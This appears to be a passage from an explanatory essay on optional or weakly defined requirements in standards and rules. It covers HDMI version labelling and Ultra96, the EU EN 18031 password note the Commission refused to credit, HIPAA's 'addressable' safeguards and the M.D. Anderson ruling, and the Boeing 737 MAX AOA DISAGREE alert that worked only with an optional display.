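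The two sides also disagree about what a version number is for. The licensing body says version numbers "are not feature sets". On this view, "HDMI 2.1" identifies the document a product was tested against. Digital Trends' *HDMI 2.1 means a lot less than you probably think* argues that each new number should mean something, because the purpose of a standard is to spare customers the technical details. Audioholics called the 2.1 label "practically meaningless" and felt sorry for manufacturers that would rather have labelled their cheaper products 2.0.

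Display Daily's *HDMI 2.0 Is Being Relabeled as HDMI 2.1* partly explains how the policy lasted. Its author had argued with HDMI's secretariat for years that version levels should have mandatory features. The secretariat had some sympathy, but the members always voted to keep the flexibility. The author proposed named bundles of features, such as "HDMI X.X Gaming" and "HDMI X.X Home Cinema". These would have worked like the profiles in the W3C guide, letting a console owner look for one name instead of six features.

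TFTCentral's *HDMI 2.2 Explained* (2025) reports that makers mostly kept selling displays with 2.0-level features as HDMI 2.0, and that most products sold as 2.1 had the faster link. The mass relabelling that critics feared therefore did not happen, and "HDMI 2.1" was decent evidence of a fast port in practice. But this depended on makers voluntarily using an older number that the licensing body had told TFTCentral they should no longer claim.

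### Does listing the features solve the problem?

The listing rule predates the Xiaomi monitor. HDTV Magazine's *HDMI Licensing Introduces HDMI Trademark and Logo Usage Guidelines* (2007) reported it 14 years earlier and gave much the same reason for it, that a version number "does not require functionality".

HDMI Licensing (2009), HDMI's licensing agent at the time, later went further and banned makers from using version numbers in labelling, packaging or promotion. The ban applied immediately to cables and by January 2012 to everything else. The agent's president, Steve Venuti, wanted buyers to choose by features instead. The ban on cables remains, but Robbins (2018) announced in *Revision to the Adopted Trademark and Logo Usage Guideline* that makers could again make limited use of version numbers for other products. If the full ban had still applied in 2021, Xiaomi could not have advertised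 its monitor as "HDMI 2.1".

A complete and accurate list of features gives a careful buyer most of what the Dell customer lacked. But the buyer still has to notice which features are missing, and TFTCentral advises assuming that an unlisted feature is absent.

Buyers also need to know what the entries mean. TFTCentral warns that "4K 120Hz" may mean a picture with reduced colour detail, which even HDMI 2.0 devices support. "FRL" means that a port uses the new signalling method, but it doesn't specify whether the port runs at 24, 32 or 48 Gbps. "Variable refresh rate" may apply only to the monitor's DisplayPort socket. Over HDMI it comes in two forms, and the PlayStation 5 supported neither when TFTCentral wrote its guide.

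Even a listed feature does not always work well. In 2020, a faulty chip kept Denon, Marantz and Yamaha receivers with HDMI 2.1 connections from passing a 4K, 120 Hz signal from an Xbox Series X to a television. Vincent Teoh of the review site HDTVTest told Audioholics' readers that many televisions with a particular MediaTek chip accept such a signal but halve its vertical resolution. Unlike a list of features, VESA's performance logo covers this kind of problem.

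### How the licensing body polices claims

The licensing body says on its 2022 page that it monitors non-compliant marketing and gets "thousands of misleading postings a year" either taken down or corrected by makers or resellers. The figure shows that somebody is checking, but without the total number of misleading postings, readers can't tell how many the checks miss.

Bramy acknowledged that catching a large number of violations was "very difficult". About a billion HDMI devices ship every year, through several thousand websites and shops. The licensing body investigates when it notices a possible violation or someone reports one. Its spokesman, Douglas Wright, told The Verge that everyone depends on makers and resellers to state the features correctly.

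Much of HDMI Licensing Administrator's more forceful enforcement targets unlicensed products. Its *HDMI LA Brand Enforcement* describes trade show patrols and factory raids that seize thousands of them. These measures do not address a licensed monitor with an incomplete list of features.

Even the simple rule against putting version numbers on cables is hard to enforce. Anyone can check for a version number, yet TFTCentral found many "HDMI 2.1" cables on Amazon. Checking a feature list is harder because the inspector has to know what the product can do. For cables, the licensing body also has certification labels that buyers can scan with a phone, and CE Pro's *Cracking Down* describes these labels as a key part of enforcement.

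### HDMI 2.2 and the Ultra96 name

The HDMI Forum released version 2.2 in June 2025, doubling the maximum bandwidth to 96 Gbps (HDMI Forum, 2025). HDMI 2.2 replaces 2.1, but TFTCentral confirmed with the licensing body that the new speeds are optional, so the version number still does not identify a device's features. A device with only 2.0-level features could be sold as HDMI 2.2.

TFTCentral also learned that makers should list the bandwidth they support but don't have to. This seems to conflict with the 2022 rule, because the licensing body's page had given 18 Gbps as an example of a feature.

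The more useful change is a new name, Ultra96, which makers may put on a device only if it is faster than HDMI 2.1 allowed. HDMI Licensing Administrator's *HDMI Ultra96 Feature Name* defines it as a maximum bandwidth of 64, 80 or 96 Gbps. The name therefore guarantees only that a device can reach 64 Gbps, two-thirds of what the number suggests. An Ultra96 cable, however, must support the full 96 Gbps, and each length of each model must pass certification.

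| Name | Highest bandwidth associated with it | Bandwidth a buyer can count on |
|---|---|---|
| "HDMI 2.1" on a device | 48 Gbps | No more than HDMI 2.0's 18 Gbps |
| "HDMI 2.2" on a device | 96 Gbps | No more than HDMI 2.0's 18 Gbps |
| "Ultra96" on a device | 96 Gbps | 64 Gbps |
| Certified Ultra High Speed cable | 48 Gbps | 48 Gbps |
| Certified Ultra96 cable | 96 Gbps | 96 Gbps |

TFTCentral would prefer makers to keep Ultra96 for cables and label devices with their actual speed, as in "HDMI 2.2 (64 Gbps)". The Forum has suggested labels for video formats. "4K120A" would mean 4K at 120 Hz without compression, "4K120B" would mean the same format with compression, and "4K120AB" would mean both. These labels would remove one ambiguity in today's lists, but makers don't have to use them.

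In August 2026, HDMI Licensing Administrator's *HDMI 2.2 Specification* still applied the name Ultra96 to devices with 64, 80 or 96 Gbps. The licensing body had revised its trademark guidelines that January, but the changes highlighted by Robbins (2026), in *HDMI LA Releases Revision to Adopted Trademark and Logo Usage Guidelines*, covered the rotation of logos, the wording of trademark notices and the preferred logo for one type of cable, not version numbers or feature lists.

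## Passwords in EU radio equipment: an optional clause the Commission refused to accept

A monitor maker that left out Adaptive-Sync risked losing some customers but faced no legal consequences. The European Union's security standards for wireless products let a device's owner go without a password. But when the European Commission recognised the standards in January 2025, it denied their legal benefit to any product that used this option.

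The law behind the standards is the Radio Equipment Directive, which sets "essential requirements" for products that use radio waves, such as phones and Wi-Fi cameras. Since 1 August 2025 these have included three on cybersecurity.

### What the EN 18031 standards cover

At the Commission's request, CEN and CENELEC wrote a series of standards called EN 18031, with one part for each of the three requirements. In Compliance Magazine's *RED's Cybersecurity Requirements Update*, an article by staff of a testing laboratory, sets out what each part covers:

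| Part | Products | What the law requires of them | Requirements in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18031-1 | Equipment that can communicate over the internet, directly or through another device | It must not harm the network or misuse its resources | 31 |
| EN 18031-2 | Internet-connected equipment, childcare equipment, toys and wearables that process personal, traffic or location data | It must protect personal data and privacy | 40 |
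| EN 18031-3 | Internet-connected equipment that lets its user transfer money or virtual currency | It must help protect against fraud | 34 |

Several parts can apply to the same product. A smartwatch that connects to the internet, records its owner's location and makes payments would probably need to meet all three. The parts overlap heavily, and the rules on passwords appear in each.

Makers don't have to use the standards, but under EU rules a product that meets an officially cited standard is presumed to meet the law. This is called the presumption of conformity. For these three requirements, this presumption also affects whether a maker may assess its own product or must involve an outside body.

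### The note under the password rules

Clauses 6.2.5.1 and 6.2.5.2 deal with password strength. In part 2 of CEN and CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), clause 6.2.5.1 covers passwords set at the factory. It requires each device either to have its own strong password or to force the user to change the password before or on first use. A maker could meet the first condition by giving each device a random password, printed on a sticker under the casing. The model name would not qualify, because an attacker could guess it.

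Clause 6.2.5.2 covers all other passwords and gives the maker three choices:

- The device forces the user to set a password on or before first use, and before it connects to a network.
- An authorised person or system sets the password, within a network that only authorised parties can enter.
- The device generates a strong password itself and reveals it only to an authorised party within such a network.

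Under each clause is the same one-line note: "The user can choose to not use any password."

The note seems inconsistent with the rest of the text, since a device can hardly force its user to set a password and also let the user do without one. The accompanying rationale calls it "imperative" to enforce distinct passwords, because many kinds of malware break into devices automatically by trying common ones. Neither the rationale nor the guidance that follows it explains the note.

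One possible explanation is that both clauses begin with "if" and apply only when an authentication mechanism (a way of checking who is asking for access) uses passwords and another part of the standard requires that mechanism. On this reading, the clauses govern how good a password must be, and the note only points out that they do not apply to a user without one. But the standard has already established that the device needs to check who is using it. If the user skips the password and nothing replaces it, the device no longer makes that check.

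### The Commission's restriction

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138*, dated 28 January 2025, added the three standards to the official list for radio equipment. In recital 6, one of the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the decision, the Commission reads the password clauses as offering manufacturers "the possibility to allow a user not to set or use any password". The Commission considers that if a manufacturer allows this, the product will not properly address the risks of unauthorised access, and its conformity with the law "would not be ensured".

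Each of the three entries in the list therefore carries a notice that the standard gives no presumption of conformity if the user is allowed not to set and use any password. The standard still contains the note about the user's choice.

The note is about what the user can do, but this reading treats the choice as the manufacturer's, because a user can skip the password only if the manufacturer has designed the device to allow it.

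The Commission treated two other weaknesses in the series differently. Part 2 describes several ways of controlling access to toys and childcare products, some of which might not work with parental controls. A maker keeps the presumption of conformity if it ensures that a parent or guardian has control. Part 3 lists four categories of methods for secure software updates, and the Commission judged that no single method was enough to protect financial assets. Where that clause applies, the maker loses the presumption for the fraud requirement regardless of how it designs the product, so a payment device could still need an outside assessment even if it forced its owner to set a strong password.

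The password restriction is milder because a manufacturer can avoid it by not letting users go without a password. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* confirms that a manufacturer that does this does not need a third-party assessment because of the restriction.

The wording leaves at least one case unclear. A device might require its owner to set a password but then let the owner turn it off in a menu. Recital 6 refers to a user who need not "set or use" a password, the notice has "set and use", and the guidance at one point mentions only setting one. The Commission's reasoning suggests that this device should lose the presumption too, since with the password off it is as exposed as a device that never had one.

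### Two cameras that follow the same standard

Two hypothetical home security cameras have the same lens, chip and software. Both connect to the internet and record people, so parts 1 and 2 of EN 18031 apply. Neither handles payments, so part 3 does not. When the owner first switches on either camera, an app asks for a password. One camera will not connect to the network until the owner sets one, while the other lets the owner skip this step.

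On the Commission's reading, the makers of both cameras could truthfully claim compliance with EN 18031-1 and EN 18031-2. But only the camera without the skip button gets the presumption of conformity for the requirements on network protection and privacy.

The difference affects how each camera can reach the market. Article 17 of the directive, which Amirifar (2025), in *CEN & CENELEC Report to EC EG RE#21*, quotes in slides for the Commission's expert group on radio equipment, gives three procedures to a maker that has applied the cited standards:

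1. Internal production control, in which the maker assesses the product itself.
2. EU-type examination, in which a notified body (an independent organisation that a national government has approved for the task) examines the design, and the maker then ensures that every unit matches it.
3. Full quality assurance, which also involves a notified body.

A maker that has not fully applied the cited standards can't use the first procedure for these requirements. The camera without the skip button can therefore go on sale after its maker's own assessment, but the maker of the other camera has to go to a notified body. According to Granite River Labs' *The Passwordless Path to RED Compliance for Connected Devices* (2025), a blog post from a company that tests such products, makers rarely use full quality assurance, so the other camera's maker would most likely choose the type examination.

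The maker of the camera with the skip button might object that it has applied the whole standard, including the note, and so belongs in the first group. Article 17 does not directly mention standards that the European Commission has cited with restrictions. The Commission's guidance, however, allows self-assessment only where the restrictions do not affect the product. That guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the directive means, but a maker that relied on the literal wording of Article 17 would still be taking a considerable risk.

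The restriction does not ban the skip button. The maker can try to convince a notified body that the camera meets the law in another way, for example by accepting commands only from a phone that the owner has physically paired with it. The maker would have to produce the evidence itself, and recital 6 gives the notified body good reason to be sceptical if the camera has no such protection.

### Devices for which a password makes little sense

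Passwords are a nuisance on some products. Granite River Labs says that smart displays and connected monitors often let users skip authentication, and that such designs would lose the right to self-assessment. A meeting-room screen may have dozens of users a week, and if it has a password, someone will probably post it beside the screen. Even the CEN and CENELEC guidance warns makers not to force a driver to change a password while the car is moving.

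There are two replies to this objection. First, the password clauses apply only where the standard requires the device to authenticate someone, so they may never apply to a product with nothing to protect. Second, a password is only one way to authenticate a user. The standard's definition of an authenticator includes a physical device, and Granite River Labs recommends fingerprints, security tokens and cryptographic keys stored on the user's phone. A maker that uses one of these instead of a password does not seem to be using the option the Commission rejected.

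Even so, makers may find it hard to tell whether the restriction applies to them. In the same post, Granite River Labs lists a "lack of password protection" among the reasons for needing a notified body, without explaining how this fits with its advice to eliminate passwords. The restriction is aimed at devices that have a password and let the user ignore it, but a cautious maker of a device that never had one might still pay for an outside opinion.

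Industry associations had complained about dependence on notified bodies well before the decision. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), which represents technology companies, argued that these bodies lacked experience in cybersecurity and would need to base their work on the harmonised standards, even though in theory they should judge a product against the law itself. If so, the assessor of the camera with the skip button may rely on a standard whose treatment of this point the Commission has rejected.

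*Ensure adequate transition periods* (2023), from the German manufacturers' association ZVEI, warned that assessment bodies are set up for regular demand and could not handle a large number of products before a single deadline. By the time the Commission issued its guidance, 24 notified bodies were competent to assess cybersecurity under the directive. Whether that was enough depends on how many products each body could examine and how many makers applied. But a maker whose only problem was the password option could avoid needing an assessment body by removing the skip button.

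One can also argue that adults should decide how to protect their own cameras, though this argument is stronger for privacy than for network security. An owner who skips the password exposes their own living room, and perhaps accepts that, but an attacker who takes over the camera can also use it against strangers. A label on the box reading "password optional" would have helped the buyer, just as "Adaptive-Sync: no" would have helped the Dell customer, but it would not have protected those strangers.

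### Denying legal credit instead of rewriting the standard

The Commission could have refused to cite EN 18031, but then every maker of an affected product would have needed a notified body, including those that had always required passwords. The Commission could also have sent the text back for correction, but the new requirements were due to apply six months after the decision, and the drafters had already taken 24 months when they were originally given 14, according to Amirifar. Citing the standard with a restriction let the Commission withhold recognition from one option immediately and leave the rest usable.

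The Commission often does this. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2191* (2022), which contains the official list, has similar notices for many other radio products. The standard for FM receivers lets a maker run discretionary tests for certain unwanted radio emissions, or no tests, but a maker that does either gets no presumption of conformity on that point. The standard for swallowable medical cameras lets the maker and the laboratory agree on a different stand-in for the human torso during testing, but the maker loses the presumption if they do. In both cases the option concerns a test, not a feature of the product.

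A practical weakness of the method is that the standard and the restriction are in separate documents. An engineer who reads only EN 18031 will find the note permitting users to go without a password, but not the restriction, which is in the Official Journal. In Compliance Magazine uses this conflict to show why readers need to check both documents.

The restriction also does little to make the compliance claim more informative, because "Complies with EN 18031-1" is still true of both cameras. If a buyer discovered that the maker had assessed its own camera, and the maker had followed the rules, the buyer could infer that the camera does not let its owner skip the password. But assessment by a notified body would not show that a camera does let its owner skip it, because any maker may choose that route.

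### The rule since August 2025

The standards writers did not get the chance to remove the option because, according to Amirifar, the Commission told them in February 2025 that it expected no further work to fix the restrictions and did not want an amendment. The working group planned only to correct obvious mistakes, such as a passage in part 3 where someone had copied "privacy assets" from another part and forgotten to change it to "financial assets". The official list of 11 December 2025, four months after the requirements began to apply, still cited the 2024 editions with the same password notices.

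National market surveillance authorities must act against products that break the directive. The restriction's effect on makers is harder to establish. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 16.2.2026 repealing Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30* (2026) has no figures on how many makers dropped the no-password option or took their products to a notified body.

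The present arrangement will end on 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, a broader EU law on the security of digital products, applies in full. The Commission plans to delete the EN 18031 standards from its list at that point. Products placed on the market before that date will remain subject to the old requirements. Standards to support the new law have begun to appear, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

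## US health data rules: safeguards that may be replaced if the reasons are written down

The European Commission denied legal credit to cameras that let their owners skip the password, but US health regulators have been more trusting with medical records. Since 2003, they have let a hospital or clinic leave out some security measures if it decides that they are not reasonable in its circumstances and writes down why.

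The regulations are binding law, so a clinic can't opt out of them as it could with a voluntary standard. But they are a good test of an idea that some voluntary standards share, that people will omit a safeguard only for good reasons if they have to put those reasons in writing. For instance, some standards require a statement of applicability, in which an organisation lists the controls it applies and explains what it leaves out.

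### Required and addressable measures

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule protects electronic health information that identifies a patient, and it applies to healthcare providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle such data for them.

The Security Rule sets broad duties, called "standards", that every organisation must meet, such as controlling access to records. Many standards include more specific measures, each marked "Required" or "Addressable". The current text, eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, lists 14 required measures and 22 addressable ones in its three sections on safeguards. Under access control, for example, giving each user a unique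 name or number is required, but encrypting data and automatically logging off inactive users are addressable.

For each addressable measure, an organisation has to work through a test in section 164.306(d):

1. It assesses whether the measure is a reasonable and appropriate safeguard in its own environment, given how much the measure would probably help to protect patient data.
2. If so, it must implement the measure.
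3. If not, it must document why, and must adopt an equivalent alternative if that would be reasonable and appropriate.

When choosing security measures, the organisation must consider its size and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost, and how likely and how serious the risks are.

An addressable measure in the Security Rule is therefore a conditional requirement, but its condition is a judgement, which the organisation that would have to pay for the measure makes first. In a telecommunications standard, the condition is usually a fact that a tester can check, such as whether a device can make calls.

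### Encryption at a small clinic

Suppose a clinic with two doctors keeps patient records on four laptops, which the doctors sometimes take home. It also has an old ultrasound machine that stores images on an internal disk.

A thief could read the records on an unencrypted laptop, and encryption software is cheap and often built in. The clinic would struggle to argue that encrypting its laptops was unreasonable, so it has to encrypt them.

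Suppose a clinic's ultrasound machine can't encrypt data and the clinic can't afford a new one. The clinic can record this as its reason for not encrypting, but it then has to look for an equivalent safeguard. It could keep the machine in a locked room, disconnect it from the network and delete images once staff have copied them to an encrypted laptop. If these steps are reasonable, the clinic must take them. It may do nothing only if no equivalent alternative is reasonable, and it still has to document that decision.

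The reasons for rejecting a safeguard can become outdated. When HHS issued the rule in 2003, encryption tools were scarce, expensive and hard for small providers to use, so a clinic that rejected encryption then may have been right. But organisations must review their security measures and update their documents as needed, and a memo from 2003 would not justify leaving a laptop unencrypted today.

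A patient told that the clinic "complies with HIPAA" learns nothing about the ultrasound machine. Under the test, the clinic must write down its reasons but doesn't have to show them to patients. The document mainly helps the clinic and government investigators, who may not ask for it until after a breach.

### How organisations read "addressable"

HHS has said since at least 2004 that "addressable" does not mean "optional", but its guidance is easy to misread. *Is the use of encryption mandatory in the Security Rule?* begins its answer with "No", then explains that an organisation must encrypt if its risk assessment finds encryption reasonable and appropriate. *What is the difference between addressable and required implementation specifications?* lists three choices, the third of which is to implement neither the measure nor an alternative. Both answers are accurate, but a busy manager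 could conclude from either that encryption is optional.

In January 2025 HHS proposed to abolish the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. In *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), the department reports that its enforcement work led it to believe organisations took "addressable" to mean optional and skipped measures even when they were reasonable. It was also concerned that some treated the broader standard that an addressable measure falls under as optional.

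The most detailed figures HHS gives come from audits in 2016 and 2017 of 166 organisations that the rule covers directly, such as hospitals and insurers, and 41 of their contractors. Only 14% of the directly covered organisations and 17% of the contractors were substantially meeting their duty to analyse security risks. 94% of the directly covered organisations and 88% of the contractors had failed to manage those risks appropriately.

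However, risk analysis and risk management are both required measures, so the audits aren't evidence that anyone misread "addressable". Organisations seem to have neglected plenty of measures that were clearly required. The audits are still relevant, because a clinic that has not analysed its risks has no sound basis for deciding that it can do without a safeguard. If only about one organisation in seven had analysed its risks properly, many of the written justifications were probably poor.

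HHS also cites a 2021 survey in which only half of healthcare cybersecurity professionals reported encrypting data in transit across their whole organisation. The other organisations may have had good reasons or adequate alternatives. HHS also describes organisations that claimed to have evaluated how changes such as a merger affected their security but had no documents to prove it. None of this evidence measures how often organisations skipped an addressable measure without recording a reason, or how good the recorded reasons were. It supports HHS's complaint about weak security better than its view that the word "addressable" was to blame.

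After a thief stole a laptop from a non-profit health system in Rhode Island, HHS found signs that the organisation had failed to encrypt patient data, even though it had decided to do so in its own assessment.

### M.D. Anderson v. HHS

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center had a similar problem, and its case reached a federal appeals court. Mondaq's *Perfection Not Required* describes three losses. In 2012 a thief stole a faculty member's laptop with data on 29,021 people, and a trainee lost a USB drive with data on more than 2,000. In 2013 a visiting researcher lost another drive, with data on nearly 3,600. None of the devices was encrypted, and HHS fined the centre $4,348,000.

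In January 2021 three judges of the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, unanimously threw out the fine. They called it "arbitrary, capricious, and otherwise unlawful" (Morgan Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Vacates Civil Money Penalty*, 2021).

The encryption measure is to "implement a mechanism to encrypt and decrypt" patient data, and the parties disagreed about what that meant. According to Midpage's *MD Anderson v. HHS*, a case summary, the centre pointed to its encryption policies, encrypted USB drives and staff training, while HHS argued that the loss of unencrypted devices showed a failure to encrypt. The court sided with the centre because, in its view, the regulation did not specify how effective a mechanism had to be or how universally an organisation had to enforce it, and did not demand "bulletproof protection". The court even suggested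 that an organisation could create a mechanism by directing employees to sign an agreement requiring them to encrypt portable devices.

There is a good argument for reading the clause this way. An organisation that faces a fine of several million dollars should be able to learn from the text what it has to do. If every unencrypted device were a violation, one careless employee could put a well-run hospital in breach. HHS wrote the rule and could have required hospitals to encrypt every portable device.

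*Why this case doesn't mean game over for HIPAA data security enforcement*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the court concentrated on the word "mechanism" and ignored "implement". An administrative judge had earlier found that the centre made only "half-hearted and incomplete efforts" to encrypt its devices and did not begin mass encryption of laptops until May 2012, after the theft. The objection is persuasive because implementing a policy normally means putting it into practice.

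Encryption is an addressable measure, so a hospital without it must explain why in writing and look for an alternative. Oddly, under the court's reading, a hospital with patchy encryption has a "mechanism" and so has no omission to justify. It must still meet its other duties, including the required one to reduce risks to a reasonable level.

JD Supra, a legal news site, notes that the ruling does not bind courts outside the Fifth Circuit. The encryption question was only the first of four grounds for the decision, according to Network for Public Health Law's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. U.S. Department of Health*. Justia's *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. United States Department* (2021) records that HHS had already conceded that it could not defend a fine of more than $450,000, about a tenth of the original.

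Even so, the case shows that an organization can follow a rule's wording without achieving its purpose. On the court's reading, M.D. Anderson could truthfully have claimed to meet the encryption clause even though a stolen laptop exposed the records of 29,021 people. Changing "Addressable" to "Required" would not have helped, because the same policies, drives and training would still have satisfied the wording.

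### What HHS proposed to change

HHS disagreed with the court but accepted that the wording needed improvement. Its 2025 proposal would define "implement" so that a safeguard counts only if it is in effect throughout the organisation and works as expected. For technology, it adds the word "deploy", meaning the technology is in place, configured and in use, so a signed promise to encrypt would no longer be enough.

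The proposal would also make almost every measure compulsory, with specific, limited exceptions. Organisations could still choose how to meet a requirement. Encryption would become a separate standard covering patient data in storage and in transit.

In 2022, HHS's advisory committee on health data had recommended a milder change that would remove the choice to do nothing but still let organisations use a documented, reasonable alternative. The clinic could then still keep its ultrasound machine in a locked room, whereas under HHS's version the machine would have to fit one of the exceptions.

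In 2013 HHS rejected a suggestion to drop "addressable" because it feared this would make the rule less flexible. By 2025 it thought that cheaper encryption and more frequent attacks outweighed that concern. The number of reported breaches had doubled between 2018 and 2023, and breaches in 2023 affected more than 160 million people. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) adds that the 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which led to the largest health data breach in US history, renewed pressure for stricter rules.

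### Objections and delay

The proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments. According to Coalfire's *The HIPAA Security Rule Update Is Delayed to July 2027*, many came from hospitals and other providers that objected to the cost, the disruption and the timetable. HHS had estimated a cost of roughly $33 billion over five years, with about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. That estimate covers the whole proposal, which would add many new duties as well as end addressable measures.

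Others objected to the loss of flexibility. *HIPAA Rule Update Needs Collaboration, Not Mandates*, an editorial in the trade magazine 24x7, called for a collaborative framework instead of "rigid mandates". HHS had already said that a small clinic could still choose a solution to suit its resources, such as cloud-based records or an outside IT firm. It also argued that small providers need strong security because criminals regard them as easy targets. The US military's health system had given up most of this flexibility by 2015, when it reported that all but three technical measures were compulsory under its own rules (Military Health System, 2015). But the military has far more money and technical staff than a clinic with two doctors.

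Makers of health-record software had a different worry, because HHS wants encryption to follow "prevailing cryptographic standards" but doesn't define them. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) says organisations would have to guess what compliance means, and points out that HHS already names specific technical publications in its guidance on data breaches.

HHS missed its May 2026 target for issuing a final rule, and in July it moved the project to its list of "long-term actions", with a new target of July 2027. LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, explains that agencies use this list for rules on which they expect no action within 12 months. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine suspect that HHS will adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones (*HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes*, 2026).

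In early November 2026, the EHR Association still did not know whether HHS would issue a final Security Rule or a new proposal. HHS updated its HIPAA privacy rules that month, but that was a separate measure on patients' access to their records and the sharing of health data (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). The existing Security Rule stays in effect while HHS works on the new one (HHS, *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*), so encryption remains addressable.

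## The Boeing 737 MAX: a safety alert that worked only with an optional display

Boeing intended the alert to be standard equipment on the 737 MAX, but because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought a separate display, and most had not. Two 737 MAX aircraft without a working alert crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The case shows how a missing feature can contribute to deaths when its absence depends on which options a customer bought. It isn't an example of an optional clause in a voluntary standard, both because Boeing intended the alert to be standard and because an aircraft maker has far less freedom than a clinic deciding whether to encrypt a laptop. A regulator must certify a new airliner's design before any airline can carry passengers in it, and every aircraft the maker then builds must match that design.

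### Two sensors, and software that used one of them

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, air stops flowing smoothly over the wings and the aircraft stalls, meaning it loses lift. The 737 MAX measures this angle with a sensor on each side of the cockpit. When a reading suggests that a stall is close, a device called a stick shaker vibrates the pilot's control column.

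Boeing also used the reading in new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the angle was high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It relied on one of the two sensors, so a single false reading could trigger it. Pilots could move the tail back with electric switches, but MCAS could push the nose down again five seconds later.

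The "AOA DISAGREE" alert was meant to appear on the flight display when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack (AOA) sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, warning pilots that a sensor might be wrong. Boeing had made the alert standard on the previous generation of the 737 in 2006 and kept it for the MAX. But on the MAX, the alert worked only if the aircraft had an optional dial showing the angle itself, and fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one. The fullest account of what went wrong is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

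### How a software fix linked the alert to the dial

Boeing changed its mind about whether the alert should depend on the optional display. In January 2014, a review with its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, produced a requirement to link the two. Collins later noticed that the high-level requirements did not mention a link and asked for clarification. In November, Boeing decided against linking them, and in early 2015 Collins delivered software in which the alert worked by itself.

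That software had a different fault. The display could show the alert alongside a flag marking the sensor data as invalid, which made the alert meaningless. In July 2015 Collins fixed this by having the software check that the dial was on the display before showing the alert. On an aircraft without the dial, the check always failed, so the alert could never appear.

Boeing retested the software, found the original fault gone, and accepted the fix about two weeks later. Nobody at Boeing seems to have realised how the fix would affect aircraft without the dial, although most airlines would buy that version. In May 2019 Boeing attributed the link between the alert and the dial to "the software delivered to Boeing", according to Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*. This was true, but Boeing had tested and approved that software.

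### What Boeing did when it found the fault

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, did not notice the fault when it certified the aircraft. Boeing found the fault in tests three months after airlines began carrying passengers on it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March 2017 | The FAA certifies the first 737 MAX model |
| August 2017 | Boeing discovers that the alert works only with the optional dial |
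| September 2017 | Boeing decides to leave the fix until 2020 |
| 16 August 2018 | Boeing produces a flight manual for Lion Air that describes a working alert |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board |
| November 2018 | Boeing tells the FAA about the fault |
| 25 February 2019 | The FAA certifies corrected software |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing all 157 people on board |
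| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |

Boeing's reviewers concluded in 2017 that the aircraft was safe without the alert, so the fix could wait for a software update planned for the launch of a new model, the MAX 10. A Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA agreed. Another employee wrote in October 2017 that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing". A colleague suggested a more routine notice because Boeing did not consider the fault a safety issue. Boeing prepared the notice but never sent it. John Hamilton, chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, later told Congress that he was "not sure why we didn't notify the customers".

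An FAA official told Reuters that Boeing had waited 13 months to tell the agency (Insurance Journal, 2019), though the dates in the table suggest the delay was closer to 15. Airlines learned of the fault indirectly, from a bulletin Boeing issued eight days after the Lion Air crash. The bulletin listed the alert as one possible sign of a false sensor reading, "if the AOA indicator option is installed".

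By then Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft, and about 200 of them had no working alert. The flight manual in effect listed a feature that those 200 aircraft lacked. An airline could see from its order that it had no dial, but nothing in the order or the manual would have led it to suspect that the alert was missing too.

The repair was fairly quick once Boeing gave it priority. Boeing sent Collins revised requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the new software 103 days later. At that pace, work that began in August 2017 could have finished before the end of that year, about ten months before the Lion Air crash. Airlines would still have had to install the update.

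### Would the alert have prevented the Lion Air crash?

The alert could best have prevented the first crash while the aircraft was on the ground. On 28 October 2018, the day before the crash, maintenance staff in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left sensor with a refurbished one whose readings were off by about 21 degrees. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker ran throughout and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit suggested cutting power to the motor that moves the tail, and the crew landed safely.

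The captain reported that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed but did not mention the stick shaker. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, explains why this misled the engineer in Jakarta. The repair instructions for those two faults called for inspecting the angle-of-attack sensors visually but not for testing their values. The instructions for an AOA DISAGREE alert included that test. The investigators thought that the crew would most likely have recorded the alert if it had appeared, and that the test would have revealed the faulty sensor.

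This is plausible, since the captain reported other messages from the same display. But it depends on people doing their jobs correctly, and several had already failed to. The captain had left the most alarming symptom out of the log. A Florida repair company had approved the faulty sensor for use, and the installation check in Denpasar had not caught the fault.

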